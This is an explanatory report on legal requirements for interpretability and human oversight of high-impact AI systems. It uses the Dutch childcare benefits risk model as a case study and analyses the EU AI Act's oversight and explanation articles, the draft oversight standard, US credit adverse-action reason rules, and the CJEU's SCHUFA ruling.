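# Interpretability and human oversight requirements for high-impact AI systems

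## What interpretability and human oversight mean, and why laws require them

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, a job or a medical treatment. A system is high-impact if its outputs can seriously affect people's rights, safety, livelihood or access to services, whatever a given law calls it. Laws and proposals in many countries set two requirements for such systems. Interpretability means that somebody can understand what the system did, and human oversight means that a person can monitor the system and overrule it. A Dutch scandal over childcare benefits shows why legislators tend to ask for both.

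### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so a parent who received too much must repay the excess. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits branch of the tax authority ran a "risk classification model" each month before it paid out childcare and rent benefits. Staff had trained the model on thousands of earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. The model gave every new application, and every change to an existing one, a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of an error. It used several dozen indicators, including income, the number of children, the distance between home and day care, and whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Applications with a low score went through automatically, according to *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's investigation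 of the model. Officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores, as many as staff could handle that month.

The Dutch state secretary for finance told parliament in a letter of 26 November 2021 that the officials reviewing files knew neither why a file had been selected nor its risk score (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*). The Dutch data protection authority had found much the same in July 2020 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*).

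Reviewers checked the application against the law and asked the parent for documents. If the documents did not arrive, or the agency failed to record them properly, the parent could wrongly lose the benefit. Until October 2019, the agency read the law extremely strictly. According to a second *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), dated 8 December, an official could reject the whole claim and demand the money back because of a missing piece of information or a small unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. The debt could easily reach tens of thousands of euros. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The affair brought down the Dutch cabinet in January 2021.

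It is harder to say how much of this the model caused, and Amnesty describes the model as a small part of the scandal. The benefits agency's later study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counted nearly 93,000 applications that the model had sent to manual review, about 26,000 of them for childcare. In 60 to 70 per cent of cases, the benefit was reduced or stopped. The study compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other kinds of checks and found no sign that reviewers had treated the model's selections more harshly. This evidence is limited because the agency's own staff read the files (though two outside professors validated the design and results), one of the two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable, and nobody reassessed whether the individual decisions had been right. The comparison suggests that people selected by the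 model were treated about as badly as everyone else under investigation at the time.

The two accounts also disagree about what happened to a parent's payments after selection. Amnesty writes that they were suspended immediately. The agency says that existing benefits continued at the old amount, while new applications and requested increases had to wait. The agency's version is probably more accurate, because Amnesty's own source, the data protection authority, describes payment of the new amount as postponed. New applicants could still wait months.

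The reviewers could approve a claim, change it or stop it. But they could not tell whether a high score came from a plausible sign of error, such as a day-care centre unusually far from home, or from the applicant's nationality, so they could not notice that the model was selecting claims badly. The agency also used the outcomes of these reviews to train the model, as new examples of correct and incorrect claims. An over-strict reading of the law by the reviewers therefore presumably taught the model to flag more of the same kinds of people.

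Hiding a score from a reviewer can reasonably be defended as a way to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. Experiments have measured how strong this bias is. An official who sees a score of 0.95 may keep looking for a fault until one turns up. None of the official accounts gives this as the reason for the Dutch arrangement, and hiding the score would have been only a partial remedy, since a reviewer on a supervision team can guess that somebody considered the file suspicious.

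The agency permanently stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with EU data protection law. By late 2024, the agency was piloting a new selection model for rent benefit. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Interpretability, and for whom

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a system reached an output and what the output means. An explanation tells a particular audience why the system produced a particular output. An inherently interpretable model hardly needs one because it is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. An example is a short table in which each fact about an applicant adds or subtracts points. For more complex models, people rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after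 the output and which may not match what the model did.

The Dutch model does not fit neatly into this division. Amnesty calls it a black box, meaning a system whose inner workings are unknown. Yet the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens obtained eight scorecards from the agency, covering March 2016 to April 2019, and each one lists the indicators and the points they carried. On the May 2018 card, nationality is worth either 8 points or minus 1. The scorecards look much like a long points table. The agency's data analysts could read the model, at least in part, but the reviewers could not because nobody showed it to them.

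Even the scorecard could explain only some things. In its December letter, the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that it could not state what effect any single indicator had had on the risk scores over the years. The weights shifted as new examples came in, and the model weighed indicators in combination, so removing one would change the others too. The card for May 2018 can still go a long way towards explaining why a certain application scored high that month. Other people need to know how much nationality mattered between 2013 and 2019, which the card can't show.

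A person affected by a decision made with the system's help needs an explanation in order to correct a mistake or contest the outcome. A Dutch parent needed to know which document was missing or which figure the agency disbelieved. A list of forty indicators and their points would have been of little use. A counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the output to change, is closer to what such a person can act on. The parents' most pressing questions were about the official's decision, more than the score that came before it, so a duty to explain only the model would have left them unanswered.

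The overseer is the person assigned to supervise the system or review its outputs. To judge how much weight an output deserves in a given case, overseers need to know what information the system used, what information it lacked, and what its numbers mean. The average Dutch risk score was 0.05, and over 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. An overseer who didn't know this would read a score of 0.5 as even odds and miss that it was far higher than usual.

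Regulators, and courts and parliaments acting in the same role, need to assess both the organisation that runs the system and the system itself over many cases. Discrimination is often visible only across many cases. In November 2019, at the request of an advisory committee, the agency set out the characteristics of the cases with the 1,000 highest childcare scores in one month. People without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with an income under €20,000 were overrepresented, a pattern that even a perfect explanation of one file would not have revealed.

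A regulator also needs records and honest answers. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits branch conceded that this was incorrect or incomplete. After two site visits and repeated demands for documents, the regulator could itself confirm the indicator's use only from March 2016 onward, because the agency had not documented the model's earlier training. It concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The ministry also seems to have had trouble keeping track of where the model was used. In a letter of December 2021, it said that the agency's investigations of organised fraud had not used the model. It withdrew that statement in a letter published the next year by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer,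 2022), because staff had added risk scores to those investigations too.

### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people monitor a system and disregard, overrule or stop it. The provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the system, shares this work with the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The Dutch tax authority was both. The arrangements differ mainly in when a person becomes involved.

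Approval of each decision means that no decision takes effect until a person agrees to it. The Dutch reviewers worked this way on the files they received. This is the most demanding and expensive form of oversight. Some 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit, and the agency considers it impossible to check every application by hand, which is why it wanted a model. So a person approved the suspicious cases and the computer approved the rest. Approval can also become a formality, particularly where automation bias is strong or the reviewer has a quota.

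Under monitoring with power to intervene, the system runs by itself while a person watches its behavior and can adjust it or switch it off. That person has to see the pattern of outputs. The agency evaluated from time to time how its model worked technically and what it yielded, but the state secretary admitted in the Ministerie van Financiën's November letter that the agency had reflected too little on the model's purpose and overall output.

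With review afterwards, the decision takes effect and a person reopens it later, because somebody complains or an auditor draws a sample. This is cheap, but it depends heavily on people coming forward. The nearly 93,000 Dutch selections led to 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals. Among the 1,200 selected files that the agency examined for *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, 102 applicants had objected or asked for a revision, and 65 of them succeeded. That success rate can't be applied to all 93,000, because the sample deliberately includes equal numbers of different outcomes and people with a strong case are more likely to object. Still, some of the people who did not object had probably also received incorrect decisions. It is hard for parents to write an objection when they don't know why they were refused.

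### Why one fixed requirement fits badly

A single rule requiring a human to approve each output and the affected person to receive the reasons would suit some high-impact systems better than others. A hospital could mostly comply because a doctor sees each patient anyway, although in an emergency the reasons would have to wait. An employer dismissing someone has time to do both properly. A lender handling thousands of small applications a day could give reasons but would find individual approval very expensive. For a weapon, human approval may be the rule's entire purpose, since reasons are of no use to the person about to be hit. These uses differ in how quickly a decision is needed, how many decisions there are, whether anyone can undo the harm, and how much relevant information the human has that the system lacks.

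Legislators can write a duty as a rule or a standard. A rule specifies in advance exactly what to do, such as showing the reviewer the five indicators that added most to the score. A standard states an aim, such as ensuring that the reviewer understands the system well enough to overrule it, and leaves its application to judgement. Rules are easy to follow and check, but they may not fit situations the drafter didn't foresee, and an organisation can comply even if the reviewer never reads the five indicators. The same standard can cover systems as different as those used for loans and weapons, but a deployer may not find out whether it has done enough until a regulator or a court decides.

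The Dutch agency had trouble with both. Whether a parent could repay a debt under a personal payment plan depended on whether the debt had arisen through intent or gross negligence, a standard that requires looking at each case. Amnesty International reports that, to get through thousands of requests, the agency instead applied the "intent or gross negligence" label by default to people whom it had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000. The agency had the opposite problem with a marker that sent all of a person's future applications and changes to manual review. The internal guidance did not make clear when to use the marker, so officials relied on their own judgement. They applied it to 233 of 600 sampled childcare applicants whom the model had selected, compared with 186 of 600 in the comparison group. It is unknown whether the loose guidance explains the gap.

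### Five questions for each law

Laws on high-impact systems use different vocabularies and mix rules and standards in different proportions. Five questions make them comparable.

1. What triggers the duty? It may be the field of use, the seriousness of the effect, or the degree to which the machine decides alone. Much hangs on this choice. In the Dutch case an official always took the decision on a selected file, so a law that covered only fully automated decisions would have missed those files. Amnesty wants the duty to inform people to apply regardless of the level of human involvement.
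2. What must be understandable, and to whom? A law may mean the model, the single output or the final decision, and it may have the affected person, the overseer or the regulator in mind.
3. What must the human be able to do? Looking at an output, departing from it and shutting the system down are different powers, and each takes time, training and authority to exercise.
4. Which features of the context change the demand? Some laws list them and some leave it at a word like "appropriate".
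5. Who checks? The deployer may assess itself, or an outside body may do it, before the system goes into use or only after someone complains. The Dutch regulator opened its investigation after a tip-off in April 2017, when the model had already been running for four years.

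## The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a regulation in force since 1 August 2024, answers the first of the five questions by a system's intended use. The law classes a system as high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses. Both the provider and the deployer then have duties, even if a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it difficult to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a benefit.

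Article 13 requires outputs that the deployer can interpret, and Article 14 lists what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 26 specifies what kind of person the deployer must appoint as overseer. Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because legislators postponed them in 2026.

### How a system becomes high-risk

An AI system can be classified as high-risk in two ways under Article 6. One is based on product safety law. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by an EU law listed in Annex I, and an outside body must assess that product before it goes on sale. AI in medical devices is often classified as high-risk this way.

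The other route to high-risk classification is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system has to match a listed use, not just operate in one of these areas. Software that ranks job applicants is on the list, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give examples for each use, exclude software that answers a new employee's questions about company policy. The Dutch benefits model would probably have qualified, since the list includes systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for public benefits.

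A system's intended purpose is whatever the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This could encourage providers to describe their products vaguely, which a European Commission draft tries to prevent. If a provider markets a general tool for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote them. A deployer can also take on the provider's duties by changing a system's purpose. This could happen to an employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants.

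Article 6(3) lets some systems out again. A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking a lawyer's bar membership number against the official register.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An audit of anonymised hiring decisions would fit.
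- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need, without analysing the case itself.

Two products of the same type can be classified differently. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter has already defined the tasks and qualifications. If the system chooses the qualifications itself, it remains high-risk because it then affects who has a chance of getting the job. The draft also treats several linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision, so a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a ranking tool into parts that look harmless.

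A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Most tools that score individuals therefore don't qualify, even if the provider says their role is limited.

The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can check the assessment later and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether these authorities read the database and question providers.

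### Whether adding a human changes the class

Published summaries of the draft guidelines differ on whether it matters if a provider adds a recruiter who must approve every ranking. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that human involvement does not affect high-risk classification. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) adds that the type of human involvement can be relevant to an exemption.

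The European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk, because it cannot change the purpose for which the provider intends the system. In the next paragraph, however, the Commission gives human involvement a small role in the Article 6(3) exemption. The type and degree of involvement can help show that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work. But a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

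In the draft's examples, a tool that sorts applicants into a "top 5" or labels them "high fit" is high-risk even though recruiters can review and override its recommendations, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that gives applicants a risk score after a background check is also high-risk. Human review is formally part of that process, but in practice the scores heavily influence who advances. A system that files the contents of CVs in a searchable database is exempt. A recruiter makes the selection in all three cases, but the cases differ in how much of the evaluation the system has already done.

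This seems a sensible choice after the Dutch case, where officials also made the final decisions. Its drawback is that an employer whose recruiter carefully reads every CV gets the same classification as one whose recruiter looks only at the top five. The law can treat them differently only later, in determining how much oversight is proportionate.

The draft makes classification depend partly on actual human behaviour. Under its interpretation, "decisions" about existing workers include those that a manager formally takes while relying significantly on the system's output. A provider has to classify its product before selling it, when it can only guess how much managers will rely on it.

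The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The final version should follow by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Article 13: outputs the deployer can interpret

Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe, "when appropriate", how the system performs for specific groups of people and, "where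 applicable", what it can do to help explain its output.

Article 13 requires providers to enable deployers to understand a system's output. Deployers can understand what an output means without knowing how the system reached it. For example, a provider can tell the deployer what a typical score is, however complex the model. The article does not require an inherently interpretable model or any particular method of post-hoc explanation.

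It also leaves open how much transparency is "sufficient". On one reading, the deployer needs to know only what the score means and its usual error rate. On a stricter reading, nobody can use a score appropriately in an individual case without knowing which facts produced it, so the provider has to supply reasons for each output. The stricter reading fits better with the overseer's power to reject individual outputs. But the words "where applicable" suggest that legislators expected some high-risk systems to offer little or no such information.

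### Article 14: what the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to:

1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
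4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in the system's operation or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a warning when an input looks unusual, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of certain cases. The five abilities the Act lists for human overseers apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". For example, a stop button matters much more for a surgical robot than for a tool that produces a list once a month.

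Article 14 does not specify when the human has to become involved. Depending on the system, approval of each decision, live monitoring or review afterwards could satisfy it. The article also sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that overseers should catch. The second ability it lists, awareness of automation bias, is particularly weak. A provider can encourage this awareness with a paragraph in the manual, but an overseer may know about the bias and still accept almost every output. Experiments are needed to find out whether such awareness helps, and the Act does not expressly require the provider to run any.

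Legislators wrote a much firmer rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In the European Commission's example, the rule does not apply to a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, because the gate is verifying that they are who they claim to be. The rule does apply if the gate also searches for the face in a criminal database.

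An inspector can easily check whether two people signed, but it is harder to check whether they verified the match "separately", since a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may just agree with it. There is also a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest. EU or national law can lift the two-person rule in these fields if it considers the rule disproportionate.

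### Articles 26 and 86: the deployer's part

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. It must also tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

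Article 26 requires overseers to have the "necessary" competence, training, authority and support, but it names no qualification or number of training hours. It doesn't specify whether overseers need authority only to reject a single output or also to halt the system against a manager's wishes. It also doesn't mention time, though time arguably counts as support. An employer might therefore comply on paper by training a recruiter properly, then give her 400 applications and too little time to review them.

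Under Article 86, a person subject to a decision that a deployer based on an Annex III system's output can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The duty covers the decision itself, so it would have applied to the Dutch parents' main questions. But Article 86 doesn't define the "main elements". A deployer could name the two or three factors that mattered most, or state only that other applicants had more relevant experience. The article doesn't require a counterfactual explanation or set a deadline for the answer.

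The right to an explanation under Article 86 is also limited in scope. It covers only Annex III systems other than those for critical infrastructure, so a patient whose doctor relied on a medical device has no claim under Article 86 if the device is high-risk only through Annex I. The right applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, and data protection law provides a similar one for certain automated decisions. Because the right depends on the system being high-risk, a provider that exempts its own product under Article 6(3) also removes the affected person's right to an explanation under the Act.

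### A recruitment ranking tool under the four articles

In a hypothetical case, an employer uses a tool to score 400 applicants for one post from 0 to 100. The recruiter has a day to read CVs and will invite eight people. The tool is high-risk because it evaluates candidates, and the exemption does not apply because predicting job performance is profiling.

Under Article 13, the provider has to tell the employer what the score means. A score of 80 might be a rank among the 400 applicants, or it might measure similarity to people the company hired before. The provider must also state in the instructions how accurate the tool is. If the provider trained it on earlier recruiters' choices, high accuracy means that its scores match those choices, including any that reflected prejudice. A recruiter who doesn't know this will probably read the score as a measure of ability.

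Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to override the tool. She can do so for the thirty CVs she has time to open, by rejecting a candidate with 91 points or inviting one with 74. She could also override the tool for the applicant in 212th place, but she never will because she'll never see that CV. Proportionate oversight of a ranking tool should therefore include a check on low-scoring applications, such as reading a random sample without seeing the scores. Article 14 doesn't expressly require this. One provider could reasonably infer it from the phrase "context of use", while another could reasonably offer only an override button.

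The recruiter is also badly placed to notice discrimination. If the tool slightly lowers the scores of people with career breaks, each score can look plausible on its own. The pattern appears only across many vacancies, so someone needs access to the combined results. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to competent people, which may mean appointing an analyst as well as the recruiter. The recruiter also needs the authority to invite a low-scoring candidate without giving more justification than she would for a high-scoring one, because otherwise it is always easier to agree with the tool.

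The applicant ranked 212th then asks for an explanation under Article 86. The employer can easily describe the system's role: it ranked the applications, and the recruiter read only the first thirty. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain because no person considered this applicant. An honest answer would have to come from the model, so the employer can give one only if the provider built in a way to extract reasons. If Article 13 did not require the provider to do that, the employer may owe an explanation it cannot give.

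No outside body has to inspect this tool before it is sold, because providers of Annex III systems, except some biometric systems, assess their own compliance. After the sale, the market surveillance authority can demand the documentation, and the applicant can complain to the authority.

### The draft standard on human oversight

All four articles can be criticised as too vague, because a careless provider can easily claim to have met requirements that rely on words such as "sufficiently", "appropriate" and "necessary". Defenders reply that technical standards will supply the detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, its system is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards.

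The standard for Article 14 will be EN 18229-3, now in draft as prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. Its headings indicate how the committee has tried to turn the word "commensurate" into a procedure.

The part on risk management starts with identifying risk scenarios, then covers a "reaction timeframe" and then the selection and documentation of measures. The DIN table of contents lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. The order of these steps suggests that the provider would account for context by first working out what could go wrong and how quickly a person would have to react, and then choosing the type of oversight. A ranking tool leaves days for a review, whereas a machine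 that can injure someone may leave less than a second. The draft also has separate headings for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and for overload and conflict, problems that Article 14 does not mention.

Other headings in the draft correspond closely to the five abilities, with clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, moving the system to a safe state, awareness of automation bias, and testing for that bias. The testing clause could go considerably further than the Act, depending on what it requires. A test that gives recruiters some deliberately wrong rankings would reveal much more than a questionnaire asking whether they have heard of the bias. For remote biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms for keeping reviewers independent, which the Act's word "separately" does not sufficiently explain.

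Even a very good standard would answer only part of the objection. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the same draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and as not specific to any sector. The standard can therefore give the provider of a ranking tool a method for choosing an oversight measure, but it probably won't specify how many CVs a recruiter should be able to read in a day. The meaning of "necessary competence" in Article 26 and "main elements" in Article 86, which both concern deployers, will depend more on guidance and court cases. The European Commission has announced further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers.

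The companion standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, matters most for Article 13 and seems to be further behind. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists it as under development. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry for part 3, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), still gave its scope as "transparency and human oversight", so the committee appears to have separated the two subjects only after that. Older documents use the number 18229-2 for a different standard, on accuracy and robustness. Part 1, on the automatic logging of events, went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

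The standards bodies have also shortened their procedure to catch up. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft can skip the formal vote if the national members approve it at the comment stage. Any comments are then held for the next version. If this applies to the oversight standard, a trade union or patient group could find a serious gap in the August draft and still see the standard published with it. The European Commission reviews finished standards before it cites them, according to its *General FAQ*, and could refuse one that falls short of the Act, but that would cause further delay.

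### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June 2026. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. It left the Act's core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

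The main argument for the delay is that the standards were missing. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025. The Commission extended it to August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), or to August 2026, according to a document from the Council of the EU. They missed the later date too for most of the standards, and by October 2026 had published only the one on quality management. Without standards, a provider of a ranking tool would have to guess what "sufficiently transparent" means, design the product accordingly and perhaps redesign it a year later. Large companies can afford that more easily than small ones. European Parliament Research also mentions difficulties in setting up governance at national level. When no authority can enforce the duties, companies that ignore them tend to gain an advantage over those that comply.

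However, the delay leaves people applying for jobs and loans without the Act's protection for another sixteen months, while employers can freely buy ranking tools. The Commission originally proposed starting the duties once standards and other support were available, with the new dates only as a final limit. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for, but the standards may not be ready by December 2027.

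The missing standards are also a better reason to postpone some duties than others. Articles 13 and 14 concern design, so a late standard can force a provider to rebuild its product. An employer that deploys a hiring tool doesn't need a technical standard to appoint a competent recruiter, give her time and authority, and tell a rejected applicant how the tool was involved. Legislators could therefore have let some of the deployer's duties start in 2026. But deployers rely on the provider for much of what they must understand and explain, so an early start would have been fair only for the parts they control themselves.

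The rules may also never reach some systems. Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Commission's draft still gives the original cut-off, 2 August 2026. If the cut-off moves along with the start of the duties, a private employer could buy a ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without any of the four articles applying, as long as nobody significantly changes its design.

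## Credit decisions and the duty to give reasons

In 1976, decades before the AI Act, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an anti-discrimination law, to require lenders to give reasons to people they turn down. EU data protection law instead gives people rights against fully automated decisions, and the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has interpreted those rights in two cases about credit scores.

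### The US list of reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies whenever a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. The lender has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. It can put its reasons in the notice or tell applicants they have 60 days to ask for them.

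The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal regulator of consumer lending. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons a lender gives for a credit decision to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

A lender must give reasons for refusing an application, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. If the application failed at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score fell in a grey band and an employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

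The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, limits how much the applicant learns. It says that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender also need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. But it must name the actual factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the connection with repayment is unclear. The commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the principal reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for everyone who applied, and the two comparisons may rank different factors first.

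One of the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report as reasons for a low score. An applicant can check whether the inquiries are hers and avoid new ones for a while, but she can't easily change her occupation. She also can't tell from the letter how many points she lost on each factor, or whether fixing one of them would have been enough.

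The duty varies with the size of the parties, but it is not reduced for lenders whose models are hard to understand. A business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Some lenders now use machine learning models whose decisions they can't easily explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the duty to give accurate reasons applies to all credit decisions, so a lender may not use a complex model if that leaves it unable to provide them. The lender can't use its "lack of understanding of its own methods" as a defence.

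The circular came close to requiring an inherently interpretable model. It warned in a note that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model. A lender that relies on them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses lenders that pick the closest reason on the sample checklist. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender sees profession as an indicator of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably also be too general, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods.

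The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, summarises the notice in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to this summary, the bureau said its general reason was that it no longer wished to issue guidance, did not dispute the content of any of the documents, and promised to review whether to reinstate some of them.

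The trade association America's Credit Unions stresses that guidance never carried the weight of law. Consumer lawyers at the NCLC reply that the statutes still bind lenders, that customers can still sue, and that courts can still find the old reasoning persuasive. Both points are correct, but their importance differs between the two circulars. The main conclusion of the 2022 circular follows almost directly from a regulation that remains in force, because a lender that doesn't know its principal reasons for a decision can't state them accurately. The 2023 circular's examples are easier to challenge because they apply the word "specific" to new kinds of data, and the CFPB itself hedged them with "likely". A court could reasonably decide that "purchasing history" is specific enough.

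### What the GDPR adds

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) reads this as a ban that applies even if nobody complains, although the article's wording could suggest that people have to invoke the right.

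As an exception, an organisation may automate such a decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Under Article 15(1)(h), an organisation must disclose on request that it takes automated decisions and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for the person. This duty applies "at least" to decisions under Article 22, so an applicant can rely on it with confidence only if her case falls under that article. Whether she can do so therefore depends heavily on who took the decision and whether a machine took it alone.

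### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay by assigning them to groups with similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

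OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to make a contract.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, answered yes. Article 22 has three conditions, and the Court found that the score met them all:

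1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble uses it broadly enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did, since it was a form of profiling.
3. It must affect the person significantly. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases in which the score was too low.

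The CJEU also argued that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no account of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her one but couldn't give it, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty on the organisation that has the information.

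Under the ruling, SCHUFA's credit scoring is still lawful if one of the exceptions covers it, and the case went back to the Wiesbaden court, which was to examine a German law on scoring, as the law firm Michalsons notes. The judges there had already expressed serious doubts about that law because it regulates how companies use scores, not how agencies produce them.

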